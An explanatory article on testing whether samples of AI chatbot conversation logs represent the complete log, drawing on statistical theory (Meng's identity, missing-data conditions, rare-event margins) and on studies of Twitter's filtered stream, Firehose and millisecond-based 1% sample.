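# Checking samples of AI chat logs against the complete record, with lessons from social-media streams

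## What it means to check a sample against a complete log

Companies that run AI chatbots keep logs of users' conversations, but hardly anyone outside those companies sees a complete log. Researchers, safety auditors and courts work from samples and use them to describe the entire service. A census-versus-sample check tests whether a sample supports such descriptions by computing the same measures on the sample and the complete log, then comparing the results. The idea is older than chatbots. Statisticians compare polls with election results, and since at least 2013 researchers have compared samples of tweets with the full stream.

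Suppose an auditor must report how often a chatbot does harm, and receives one million of its several billion conversations. If 100 of the million are harmful, the estimated rate is one in 10,000. That estimate may be off because the sample happened to include slightly too many or too few harmful conversations, and because the company's way of choosing the sample may have favoured harmless ones. A bigger sample reduces the error from chance but not the error from how the company chose the conversations.

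### Logs, frames and draws

Five terms recur whenever people compare samples with logs.

| Term | With tweets | With chats |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete log**: every record a service produced in a stated period, or the nearest thing to it that still exists | Every public tweet posted in March | Every conversation users held with a chatbot in March |
| **Sampling frame**: the list of records from which someone actually draws the sample | The March tweets still online on the day of collection | The March conversations left after the company sets business accounts aside |
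| **Inclusion probability**: the chance that a given record enters the sample | 1 in 100 for every tweet, if a computer picks 1% at random | 1 in 1,000 for a consumer's conversation, zero for a business customer's |
| **Coverage**: the share of the records in the complete log that appear in the sample | 400,000 of the million tweets about a storm, or 40% | One million of two billion conversations, or 0.05% |
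| **Simple random draw**: a selection in which every set of records of the same size is equally likely | Number all the tweets and let a computer pick 10,000 numbers | Number all the conversations and do the same |

"Coverage" has two meanings. *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) uses it for the ratio of the tweets in a free Twitter feed to those in the Firehose, Twitter's paid feed of every public tweet. The table uses it in the same sense. Survey statisticians use it for the percentage of the population of interest that the sampling frame includes, as Lohr defines it in *Coverage and Sampling*. By that definition, a frame that includes the whole population has 100% coverage even if the sample is tiny.

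A random sample cannot represent records missing from the frame, the list from which it is drawn. If a company samples randomly from its consumer accounts, the sample will hold no information about its business customers. Statisticians often correct for unequal chances of selection by weighting. As Statistics Canada's *3.5 Estimation* explains, a record with a 1-in-50 chance of selection stands for 50 records, so it counts 50 times. A record with no chance of selection cannot be weighted this way, because its weight would be one divided by zero.

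A simple random draw also requires more than an equal chance for every record. If someone takes every fourth name from a list of 400, starting at a random place among the first four, each name has a one-in-four chance of selection, but only four different samples are possible. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling* gives the example of a grocery store whose staff list is ordered by section, with ten people in each section and the manager first. Taking every tenth name can produce a sample of only managers. Any list with a repeating pattern carries this risk, and logs in chronological order often have one.

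A complete log covers everything recorded on a service, but it is not a complete account of the people who use it. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), which adapts the error categories of survey research to data from online platforms, points out that researchers can sometimes reach every record and so hold a "census of the platform". Even then, the records do not match people one to one, because an account may belong to an organisation or a program, and some users leave far more records than others. An auditor therefore cannot work out the harm rate per person from the rate per conversation alone.

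### Why records are missing

Survey researchers divide sampling error into two parts, which Sen and colleagues call sampling variance and sampling bias. Variance is error due to chance. If half of all records have some feature, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within about 3 percentage points of the truth, and a sample of 100,000 within about 0.3. Bias arises when some records are systematically less likely to be selected than others. If bias shifts the estimate by 5 points, it does so at both sample sizes, so the larger sample reduces only the variance.

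Whether the bias can be corrected depends on its cause. In the easiest case, a disk fails and destroys records regardless of their content, and the remaining records are as good as a smaller random sample. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes how analysts before 1976 commonly assumed that all their missing data was of this kind. That year, the statistician Donald Rubin set out a weaker condition, misleadingly named "missing at random". Under this condition, whether data is missing can depend on things the analyst can see, so long as it does not also depend on the missing values themselves.

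Suppose half of a chatbot's conversations come from consumers and half from businesses, and the rate of harmful conversations is 10 per 100,000 among consumers and 1 per 100,000 among businesses. The true overall rate is 5.5 per 100,000, but a sample that is 90% consumer conversations will show 9.1. If the auditor knows the real split, and if the selection within each group was random, the auditor can correct this by measuring each group's rate separately and giving the two rates equal weight.

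Suppose that consumers delete half of their harmful conversations and almost none of the others. The consumer rate in the log drops from 10 to 5. Reweighting by account type can't correct this, because deletion depends on whether a conversation is harmful, which is what the auditor wants to measure.

An analyst can't tell these two situations apart from the surviving records alone. Rubin's condition is the weakest simple one under which an analyst can ignore the cause of the gaps, but *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* notes that it is untestable. According to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013), Rubin's definition concerned the particular data in hand, but several later authors cited Rubin for a stronger condition that must hold for every dataset the same process could have produced. An auditor who reads that a company's data are "missing at random" should ask how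 the records actually went missing.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Most conversations with a chatbot are harmless, which makes luck a bigger problem than the size of the sample would suggest. If a random draw of n conversations comes from a log in which a share p is harmful, the expected number of harmful ones is n times p. Counts of rare events follow, to a good approximation, the Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard deviations. Dividing by the expected count gives the margin as a fraction of the rate itself:

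relative 95% margin ≈ 1.96 / √(np)

If the auditor reads a million conversations and the true rate of harm is one in 1,000, the auditor expects to find 1,000 harmful conversations, with a margin of error of about 6% either way. At one in 10,000, the expected count falls to 100 and the margin grows to about 20%. At one in 50,000, the expected count is 20 and the margin is 44%. Whatever the true rate, the auditor needs about 384 harmful conversations to get within 10%. At a rate of one in a million, that means reading 384 million conversations.

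Public health offices have dealt with this for decades, since deaths from a given cause in a small group are also rare. *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, describes the rules of the US National Center for Health Statistics. For data up to 2022, the Center printed an asterisk in place of any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, where the standard error is at least about 23% of the rate. Kochanek and colleagues call that cut-off "somewhat arbitrary". For counts below about 100, they advise against a symmetrical margin of error and use a method based on the gamma distribution instead. For 50 deaths, this method gives an interval from 26% below the observed rate to 32% above it, compared with 28% each way for the symmetrical margin.

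The gamma method also works when a sample contains no harmful conversations. If an auditor finds none in a million, the upper 95% limit on the count is about 3.7, so the true rate could be as high as 3.7 per million, or 7,400 harmful conversations in a log of two billion. All these margins assume a simple random sample and account only for chance variation.

### Meng's identity

How much harm does a biased selection do, compared with luck? The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a way to put the two on the same scale. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the difference between a sample's average and the true average is always the product of three numbers:

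error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of all records that are in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across records. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the complete log between whether a record is in the sample and its value for the quantity. If harmful conversations are less likely than others to enter the sample, ρ is negative and the sample understates the harm.

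To prove the identity, let R equal 1 for each record in the sample and 0 for every other record in the log, and let G be the quantity of interest. The sample average of G is the average of R × G over the whole log, divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtracting the true average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term. The proof assumes nothing about how the records were selected, so the identity holds for a court's sample as well as for a random one.

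A simple random draw keeps ρ tiny, typically around one divided by the square root of the number of records in the log, or about 0.00003 for a log of a billion conversations. Meng shows that ρ also shrinks this way as the log grows under other kinds of probability sampling, which select records at random with known probabilities. Without such a design, ρ is not guaranteed to shrink in this way.

Suppose a sample has an f of 1% and a ρ of 0.005, which most people would call no correlation. The ratio (1 − f)/f is then 99. Statisticians use the term effective sample size for the number of random draws that would be equally accurate. We can find it by setting the squared error from the identity equal to the squared error of a random sample, which is about σ² divided by the number of draws. The σ² cancels, and the answer is 1 / (99 × 0.005²), or about 404. The number of records in the sample doesn't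 enter the calculation, so one million conversations out of 100 million are about as accurate as 404 random draws, and so are ten million out of a billion.

Meng's figure of 0.005 comes from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, in which the correlation between answering and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that level, answers from 1% of all eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would have a real margin of error of about 5 percentage points, while the textbook formula gives 0.06. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found a correlation of −0.0030 among confirmed voters in the 2024 edition of the survey, even though the pollsters had matched their respondents to the adult population. Using all respondents, Chooi calculated that the poll of 4,222 people in Texas was only as accurate as a random sample of 19.

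Harmful conversations are rare, whereas elections split voters nearly in half. Meng cautions that the possible range of ρ narrows when the outcome is rare, so a correlation that looks negligible can still matter to an auditor. With a harm rate of one in 10,000 and f of 1%, a ρ of +0.005 would make the rate in the sample six times the true rate. If harmful conversations had half the normal chance of selection, ρ would be only −0.0005, and the auditor would report half the true rate. The lowest possible ρ is about −0.001, at which the sample contains no harmful conversations.

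ρ can't be calculated from the sample alone, because every record in the sample has R equal to 1 and a correlation requires R to vary. Weighting often reduces the correlation, but Meng argues that weights built on a partial understanding of the selection will not bring it down to the level of a random draw. Measuring the error requires the complete log or an independent count of the same thing.

### The check itself

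To check a sample against a complete log, an analyst computes the same measures on both and takes the differences. These are harder to interpret than to compute, because even a perfect random draw will differ somewhat from the log. The analyst therefore needs a benchmark, made by taking many simple random draws from the complete log, each the size of the sample, and computing the same measures on every draw. Morstatter and colleagues made 100 such draws for each day they studied, to find out whether the mismatches came from the way Twitter selected its sample or would appear in any random sample.

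If one in 10,000 conversations in the complete log is harmful, random samples of a million conversations will contain 100 harmful ones on average, and about 95% of the samples will contain between 80 and 120. A sample with 88 is within that range, but one with 55 is four and a half standard deviations below the average, too low for chance to be a serious explanation. For a simple rate like this one, a formula gives the same spread as repeated sampling. For more complicated measures, such as a ranking of the most common topics, there may be no convenient formula, and repeated sampling is the practical way to learn how much results vary by chance.

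A sample can pass this check even if the selection is biased or the labels are wrong. If a random sample of a million conversations would contain about 100 harmful ones, a selection that loses one in ten of them would leave about 90, which is well within the normal spread. The check also can't detect measurement errors that affect the sample and the log equally. If the labeling software misses half of the harmful conversations in both, the two will still agree.

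During the COVID-19 pandemic, government vaccination records served as a complete log against which surveys could be checked. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with the official count for US adults in the first half of 2021. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high by May. Another survey, which recruited people by post from a list of addresses and had about 1,000 responses per round, was about 4 points off. Judged against the official count, the Facebook survey's April estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The official count had flaws too, and a 5% error in it would put the Facebook survey's May overestimate anywhere from 14 to 20 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands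 using vaccination data* found the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with 2,700.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Facebook survey in the US, objected to an early version of the American comparison in *Big data, big problems*. They accepted that the survey overstated vaccination but said its purpose was to spot trends and compare places. Meng's identity covers only averages. They found that a random sample would need more than 70,000 people early in the campaign, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer, to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did. They have a point, and Meng had also written that data quality depends on the purpose. An auditor can use a biased sample to tell whether harm rose after a model update if the bias stays constant, but not to state the rate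 of harm.

A sample's bias sometimes stays similar over time. Chooi used the average correlation from the 2016 survey to correct the 2024 estimates of Trump's vote, and the typical error across states fell from 13 percentage points to 5. When bias is this stable, someone who sees a complete log only once could use that check to help correct later samples. But bias can also reverse. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that most German vaccination surveys understated the vaccination rate in the first months of the campaign and overstated it later. A correction worked out in the spring of 2021 would have made the autumn figures worse.

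## Twitter's filtered stream against the Firehose

Few researchers in the early 2010s could afford the Firehose, so many used the filtered stream, which was free. A researcher gave Twitter a list of keywords, map areas or accounts, and Twitter sent back matching tweets as people posted them. According to Twitter's documentation, this feed would never carry more than 1% of all tweets at a given time. When more tweets matched, Twitter sent only some of them and did not disclose how it chose them. Morstatter and colleagues wanted to know how much this affected research findings, and they knew of no earlier study that had measured it.

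"Is the Sample Good Enough?" compared the filtered stream with the Firehose using tweets about the conflict in Syria from 14 December 2011 to 10 January 2012. Both streams received the same request, which covered tweets with any of 13 hashtags (labels such as #syria or #homs that users add to mark a subject), tweets sent from inside a box around Syria, and tweets from the account @SyrianRevo. The Firehose returned 1,280,344 tweets and the filtered stream returned 528,592.

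### Coverage

The filtered stream contained 43.5% of the matching tweets on an average day and 41.3% over the whole 28 days. The second figure is slightly lower because Twitter passed on a smaller share of the tweets about Syria on the busiest days, which count most toward the total. Anyone counting tweets in the filtered stream would therefore have underestimated the peaks. An auditor who received a fixed number of chat conversations each day would have the same trouble spotting a surge.

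The 1% limit doesn't easily explain losses this large. Morstatter and colleagues put Twitter's total traffic at 400 million tweets a day, which would make the limit four million a day. Their Syria request matched about 46,000 a day. They suggest that the Western holidays may have lowered the limit by reducing traffic, but traffic would have had to fall to about a hundredth of its normal level for the request to reach the limit. Tromble, Storz and Stockmann (2017), in *We Don't Know What We Don't Know*, later used the filtered stream to collect tweets with a hashtag about a US healthcare bill and received every one, at about 16,000 an hour, compared with about 1,900 an hour matched by the Syria request.

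So something else may have removed many of the tweets, such as another limit or a fault in the collection. *Working Within a Black Box* (Driscoll and Walker, 2014) explains that when Twitter withheld tweets because of the limit, it sent the user a running total of the number withheld. Tromble and colleagues point out that Morstatter's team did not report whether it received any of these messages. The comparison is still useful because it measures how the sample differs from the complete log, whatever the reason, but it's less certain that Twitter's selection rule caused the differences.

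### Hashtags

Researchers often want to know which hashtags are the most popular. Morstatter and colleagues ranked the hashtags in each set of tweets and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. To calculate it, one takes every possible pair of hashtags and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

C is the number of pairs in the same order, and D is the number in opposite orders. T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the Firehose, and T₂ is the number tied only in the filtered stream. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Ten hashtags make 45 pairs, so if there are no ties and five pairs are in opposite orders, the correlation is (40 − 5)/45, or 0.78.

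They calculated this for lists of 10 to 1,000 hashtags on five days chosen to represent the full range of coverage. Long lists agreed well, but the results for short lists varied a lot. In some cases the correlation was negative, meaning that more pairs were in opposite orders than in the same order, which is a worse match than shuffling the top hashtags at random would give on average.

### Separating bias from sample size

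The poor rankings could have come from biased selection or just from the size of the sample. To find out which, Morstatter and colleagues used random draws as a benchmark, taking these steps for each of the five days:

1. Count the tweets that the filtered stream returned that day.
2. Draw the same number of tweets at random from that day's Firehose tweets, without picking any tweet twice.
3. Compare this draw with all of the day's Firehose tweets, using the same measure as for the filtered stream.
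4. Repeat the draw and the comparison until there are 100 results.
5. Check whether the result for the filtered stream falls within the range of those 100 results.

For the top ten hashtags, the random draws had very high correlations with the Firehose, because popular hashtags appear in so many tweets that chance rarely changes their order. Suppose one hashtag appears in 5,000 tweets and another in 4,000. A random 40% of the tweets would contain about 2,000 of the first and 1,600 of the second, and each count would usually be within 70 of its expected value. The filtered stream was about as large as such a draw, but the top hashtags were often in the wrong order, so its size wasn't the problem. For long lists, the filtered stream and the random draws had similar correlations with the Firehose, so there was little sign of bias there.

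The method requires a complete log only until researchers have drawn the random samples and computed the measures. They can then report the results without sharing the log. That would matter a lot for chat records, which are private, unlike public tweets.

### Topics

Morstatter and colleagues also tested whether a researcher would find the same subjects of discussion in both feeds. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. In a topic about fighting in a city, "shelling", "killed" and the city's name might have high probabilities.

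The researchers had the algorithm find 100 topics in the filtered stream's tweets and 100 in the Firehose's. The algorithm puts topics in no particular order, so they had to decide which topics to compare. They scored each possible pair by the number of words the two topics shared, divided by the number of distinct words in the two topics combined. Then they chose the set of pairs with the highest total score.

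For each pair, they measured the difference between the two sets of word probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If S is the topic from the filtered stream, F is the topic from the Firehose, and M is the average of the two, the divergence is:

JS = ½ KL(S‖M) + ½ KL(F‖M)

KL(S‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over all words of each word's probability in S times the logarithm of its probability in S divided by its probability in M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the two topics are identical. If two topics have only two words each, and one splits its probability 70–30 while the other splits it 50–50, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.02 with natural logarithms.

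Finally, they averaged the divergence over all the pairs and ran the same analysis on 100 random draws for each day. The last column of the table shows how far the filtered stream was from the average random draw, in standard deviations of the draws.

| Day | Coverage | Filtered stream | Random draws: mean | Random draws: standard deviation | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
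| 27 December | Lowest | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 24 December | Lower quartile | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 6.0 |
| 29 December | Median | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 18 December | Upper quartile | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| 19 December | Highest | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 3.0 |

On 27 December, the filtered stream's divergence from the Firehose was 0.024. Random samples of the same size had an average divergence of 0.017, so about 70% of the stream's divergence would have been there even without biased selection. Sample size doesn't explain the remaining 0.007. This excess was smaller on the days with better coverage: 0.001 on 18 December and 0.003 on 19 December.

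Morstatter and colleagues used a threshold of three standard deviations and concluded that the filtered stream did significantly worse than random draws on four of the five days. One of the four, 19 December, is exactly on the threshold. The differences in the last column match those calculated from the rounded figures in the other columns, and rounding matters when a standard deviation is only 0.001, so the exact difference for 19 December could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 8 standard deviations. Still, the filtered stream did worse than the average random draw on all five days, so the overall finding doesn't depend on that one result.

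### Retweet networks

When a user retweets someone, they pass that person's tweet on to their own followers. Morstatter and colleagues built a network linking each user to everyone they had retweeted. To find the most influential users, they ranked them by how many different people had retweeted them. On an average day, the filtered stream's top 100 included 53 of the true top 100, with a range from 36 to 82. When they combined all 28 days, it included 73.

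Using more days of data didn't always help. From the filtered stream, the researchers identified an average of 4.2 of the top ten users per day and four over the full period. On at least one day, they identified none. They also ranked users by betweenness, which is high for people who connect groups that would otherwise be far apart. By this measure, they identified about 55 of the top 100 users, whether they used one day of data or 28.

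The filtered stream reproduced the network's overall structure more reliably. Over the 28 days, the largest connected group contained 95.5% of users in the Firehose network and 92.9% in the filtered stream's network. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often a user's contacts are also linked to each other, was 0.053 and 0.050 respectively. A sample can therefore describe a whole network fairly well while misidentifying many of its leading members.

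We don't know how much of this was due to bias, because Morstatter and colleagues compared hashtags and topics with random draws but didn't do the same for the networks. A random draw of the same size would probably also have missed some of the top 100, especially those near the bottom of the list.

They did notice that the filtered stream covered users and links at about the same rate as tweets, and they took this as a good sign that it didn't favour certain users, such as very active ones. I̶n̶ ̶f̶a̶c̶t̶

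A simple random sample of 41% of tweets should preserve at least 41% of the links in the retweet network, because a link stays if even one of the retweets behind it is in the sample. The filtered stream preserved 37.6%. Part of the shortfall may come from busy days, if people retweeted more on the days when coverage was low.

### Locations

Some tweets are geotagged with the coordinates of where the user sent them. The Firehose returned 18,579 geotagged tweets and the filtered stream returned 16,739, or 90.1%, far above its coverage of tweets in general. Morstatter and colleagues attributed this to the map box in their request. Their figures imply that the filtered stream contained about 99% of the geotagged tweets from inside the box and 39% of those from outside it. They concluded that researchers who use a map box can be confident of getting nearly all the geotagged tweets.

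This helps someone studying tweets from a particular place, but it distorts the sample as a whole. Geotagged tweets made up 3.2% of the filtered stream and only 1.5% of the Firehose. By Meng's identity, the correlation between being geotagged and being in the sample was about 0.12. The half a million tweets in the filtered stream gave an estimate of the geotagged share only about as accurate as one from 49 tweets drawn at random.

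Outside the box, North America accounted for 27.5% of geotagged tweets in the filtered stream and 22.3% in the Firehose, an overestimate of 5.2 percentage points. The filtered stream underestimated Asia's share by 4.2 points. These percentages come from only 1,066 tweets in the filtered stream and 2,720 in the Firehose. Morstatter and colleagues considered the two distributions similar but did not test this with random draws. A random draw of 1,066 of the 2,720 tweets would usually put North America's share within two points of the true figure, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But the excess is only about 55 tweets, which a few prolific users could have posted, so the pattern may not hold in another month.

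About 28% of the geotagged tweets from outside the box had coordinates in the middle of an ocean, and many of these were presumably wrong. Comparing the two feeds couldn't reveal this problem because the share of such tweets was almost the same in both.

### Comparing two samples without the Firehose

Researchers who can't get a complete log sometimes compare two samples. González-Bailón, Wang and colleagues (2012) did this in *Assessing the Bias in Communication Networks Sampled from Twitter*, using tweets about protests in Spain in May 2012. They collected one sample through Twitter's search service with a short list of hashtags, and a larger one through the filtered stream with 70 hashtags. They found that the search service over-represented the best-connected users. But the samples differed in both service and hashtags, so either could have caused the difference.

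The published version, *Assessing the bias in samples of large online networks* (González-Bailón, Wang and colleagues, 2014), added a third set of tweets to separate the two causes. This set contained the tweets from the filtered stream that matched the short list, which now had six hashtags.

| Service | Hashtags | Tweets | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 6 | 272,944 | 71,118 |
| Filtered stream | 6 | 434,905 | 100,368 |
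| Filtered stream | 70 | 1,026,291 | 216,716 |

The conclusion changed when both services were compared using the same six hashtags. The search service then gave users lower centrality scores than the filtered stream did, especially users with few connections. The shorter list of hashtags had made the network look too centralised, so the choice of hashtags could matter more than the choice of service. The two most common hashtags appeared in about three quarters of the tweets, yet the longer list more than doubled the number of authors, mostly by adding people on the edges of the discussion. Those people matter in a protest because they are the crowd that a movement has to mobilise.

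González-Bailón and colleagues also used random draws, as they had in their 2012 version. They drew 1,000 random sets of users from the larger network, each with as many users as the smaller network, and kept only the links within each set. Networks of mentions showed more bias than networks of retweets.

These draws are a harsher test than the ones in the Firehose study. If someone picks 38% of users at random, a link is kept only if both of its users are picked, which happens about 14% of the time. In the comparison of the short and long hashtag lists, the random networks of mentions would have had about 40,000 links on average, while the real network from the short list had 119,235. Some of this difference therefore comes from drawing users instead of tweets. An auditor of chat logs would face the same choice between drawing messages, conversations or users, and should draw whichever unit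 the provider used to select the sample.

Any comparison of two samples is also limited. Driscoll and Walker note that finding bias in the search service relative to the filtered stream doesn't tell us whether the filtered stream is biased too. Checking the filtered stream for bias requires something close to the complete log.

### Beyond Syria

The Firehose study covered a single subject over 28 days, and its tests with random draws covered only five of those days. Morstatter and colleagues said they hoped to repeat the work on natural disasters, protests and elections. They didn't know Twitter's selection rule, so they couldn't predict the bias for another subject. Other researchers later discovered that Twitter chose its separate 1% sample by the millisecond in each tweet's timestamp. Others measured the filtered stream's losses on more subjects.

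Tromble and colleagues repeated the test with 100 random draws on political events in the United States in 2017, using a paid service that supplied all the matching tweets. For two smaller events, the filtered stream stayed under its limit and returned almost all the tweets. For Donald Trump's inauguration and a speech he gave to Congress, Twitter applied the limit and the stream returned about two thirds of them. For each of these two larger events, the researchers ranked the most common hashtags, the most mentioned accounts and the most active users, using seven list lengths for each ranking. Of the 42 resulting rankings, 40 fell outside the range that would contain 95% of random draws.

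The direction of the bias also changed between the two events. After accounting for other features of the tweets and their authors, Tromble and colleagues found that retweets had 74% lower odds than other tweets of appearing in the filtered stream during the inauguration. During the speech, less than six weeks later, retweets had 42% higher odds. As with the German vaccination surveys, a correction based on the first event would have increased the error in the second.

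## Twitter's 1% sample and its selection by the millisecond

The filtered stream's bias changed from one event to the next, so researchers needed a way to detect it each time without buying the Firehose. Twitter had another free feed, the 1% sample, which carried about one in a hundred public tweets, whatever their subject. If Twitter picked those tweets at random, researchers could check the filtered stream against them. In *When is it Biased?*, Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu (2014) worked out how to do this.

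Other researchers had already assumed the selection was random. *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network* (2011), which measures mood from the words in tweets, describes the tweets in Twitter's feeds as "effectively chosen at random".

### A yardstick for the filtered stream

Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu first tested the 1% sample itself. For four hours on 30 August 2013 they collected the entire sample, 734,172 tweets, and kept those containing the word "syria". For the same hours they obtained every public tweet with that word, 214,383 tweets, from Gnip, a company that resold the Firehose. They ranked the hashtags in both sets and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, with 100 random draws as a benchmark. The correlation was 0.99 for the top ten hashtags and 0.55 for the top 40, and the random draws followed a similar pattern. The 1% sample's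 correlation was sometimes more than one standard deviation from the average of the random draws, but a random sample would be that far off about a third of the time.

They then tested whether the two rankings were unrelated, rejected that hypothesis for every list length, and concluded that the 1% sample was representative. This last test is weak because even a badly biased sample's ranking of hashtags would bear some relation to the real one, so the sample would pass. The comparison with random draws is better evidence, but it covers one word over four hours, and 1% of 214,383 is only about 2,100 tweets.

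To look for bias in a hashtag's popularity over a day, they took these steps:

1. Count the tweets with the hashtag in each hour, in the filtered stream and in the 1% sample.
2. Standardise both sets of counts by subtracting the day's mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that feeds of different sizes can be compared.
3. Make 100 new versions of the 1% sample by drawing tweets from it at random, allowing the same tweet to come up more than once, and standardise their counts too. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.
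4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the 100 versions for each hour.
5. Mark the filtered stream as biased in any hour when it is more than three standard deviations from that mean.

Bootstrapping shows how much the count in a small sample could vary by chance. If the 1% sample has 50 tweets with a given hashtag in some hour, most of the resampled versions will have between 36 and 64. For the hashtag #believemovie on 5 August 2013, the filtered stream understated a peak between the tenth and eleventh hours and overstated two peaks after the sixteenth hour.

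Standardising the counts means the method compares only the shapes of the two curves. If Twitter dropped 60% of a hashtag's tweets in every hour, the shape would hardly change and the method wouldn't detect the loss.

Rare hashtags are also a problem. If the 1% sample has no tweets with a hashtag in some hour, none of the bootstrapped versions will have any either, so they have no spread to compare with. This happened only four times for the ten most popular hashtags but far more often for less popular ones. Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu reply that a request for a rare hashtag would seldom reach Twitter's limit anyway.

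A 1% sample can be too small even when it is perfectly random. In *Effects of Sampling on Twitter Trend Detection*, Yates, Kolcz and colleagues (2016) tracked flu through mentions of its symptoms in all public tweets from 2012, then repeated the analysis on random samples of those tweets. For the United States as a whole, a 1% sample did almost as well as the full set. For 70 separate cities, the average correlation with Google's flu estimates fell from 0.43 with the full set to 0.18 with the 1% sample.

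### Identical samples

Another way to test a sample without the complete log is to collect it twice. Joseph, Landwehr and Carley (2014), in *Two 1%s Don't make a whole*, opened several connections to Twitter and tracked the same popular keywords on all of them at once. On average, more than 96% of the tweets from one connection also came through all the others. The remaining tweets had similar structures and came from similarly popular users, so the researchers attributed the differences to a technical fault. They concluded that findings from one sample would probably hold for any other sample a researcher could have collected.

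Their study used the filtered stream, although Yates and colleagues describe it as a test of the 1% sample. Paik and Lin (2015) did test the 1% sample in *Do Multiple Listeners to the Public Twitter Sample Stream Receive the Same Tweets?*, using six collections made in Europe, Asia and the United States over three days in March 2015. The collections held 12.8 million different tweets in total. For any two collections, between 99.66% and 99.98% of the tweets found in either were found in both. The few missing tweets were bunched in particular hours, which suggests temporary faults.

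Two independent random 1% samples would overlap by only about 0.5%, because each tweet would have a one in 10,000 chance of being in both and about a one in 50 chance of being in at least one. An overlap above 99% means that Twitter made one selection and sent it to everyone. When Svensson (2009), in *Streaming API*, a thread on Twitter's developer forum, asked whether two users would receive the same sample, a Twitter engineer, John Kalucki, confirmed that they would.

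Repeated random draws give different results, and the variation shows how large an error chance is likely to cause. Repeating a fixed selection returns the same tweets and therefore the same error. In Meng's identity, ρ depends on which records are in the sample, so it is the same for every copy. A sample with no weather reports would lead every researcher who used it to conclude that nobody posts about the weather. Agreement between copies does show that researchers can reproduce each other's work, which is what Paik and Lin wanted to know.

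### Ten milliseconds of every second

Users had begun guessing at Twitter's selection rule by 2009. In one forum thread, a developer noticed that the ID numbers of the sampled tweets all seemed to end in two digits from 00 to 04. That is five in every hundred, which matched the size of the free sample at the time, about 5% of all tweets. Twitter later cut the sample to 1%.

Kergl, Roedler and Seeber (2014), in *On the endogenesis of Twitter's Spritzer and Gardenhose sample streams*, worked out the newer rule from the IDs. Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022), in *This Sample seems to be good enough!*, explain that each ID by then combined several numbers: the time, in milliseconds, when the tweet reached Twitter's server; numbers identifying the server and the process running on it; and a counter to distinguish tweets that arrived in the same millisecond. Anyone could read the arrival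 time from an ID.

Twitter chose tweets for its 1% sample solely by the millisecond in which they arrived. According to *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter, 2018), a tweet entered the sample if it arrived in milliseconds 657 to 666 of any second, a window of ten milliseconds, or 1% of the second. Twitter also gave some academics a 10% sample, which used milliseconds 657 to 756 and so included the whole 1% sample. A separate 10% sample for paying customers used every millisecond whose middle digit is zero, such as 305 or 708.

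This rule is deterministic, so any randomness has to come from the people who post. Morstatter, Dani and colleagues (2016), in *Can One Tamper with the Sample API?*, explain why that works for most of them. Nobody can press a button with millisecond precision, and network delay adds more uncertainty. A tweet about football is therefore as likely as a tweet about taxes to arrive in millisecond 660. Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues collected tweets from one second in each of 24 hours and found that they arrived, on average, 502.1 milliseconds into the second. An even spread would give 499.5, but an average can't rule out bunching at particular milliseconds.

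### Accounts that post on a schedule

A program that posts the temperature every ten minutes sends each tweet at the same millisecond of the second by its own clock. If the network delay is steady, the tweets also arrive at about the same millisecond. For about one in a hundred such programs, that millisecond falls inside Twitter's sampling window, and most of their tweets enter the sample. The sample will contain almost nothing from the others.

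Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter demonstrated this with a program that posted a tweet every 42 seconds. Of its 4,512 tweets, 58% arrived in milliseconds 778 to 787, and none arrived in the window from which Twitter drew the 1% sample. A random 1% selection would have included about 45 of them, and the chance of it including none would have been about 2 in 100 billion billion.

Suppose 1,000 weather stations each post 100 tweets a day, and each station's tweets always arrive at the same millisecond of the second. A random 1% sample would contain about 1,000 tweets from roughly 630 stations. Twitter's rule would also select about 1,000 tweets on average, but they would be all the tweets from about ten stations, so an average temperature would depend on ten places. The number of tweets would be unreliable too, because three more or fewer stations would change it by 300, whereas the number in a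 random sample would usually stay within about 60 of 1,000.

If we treat each station's millisecond as random, every tweet has a 1% chance of selection, but all the tweets from one station enter the sample together or not at all. The grocery store's staff list had the same flaw, since every name had an equal chance of selection but very few different samples were possible.

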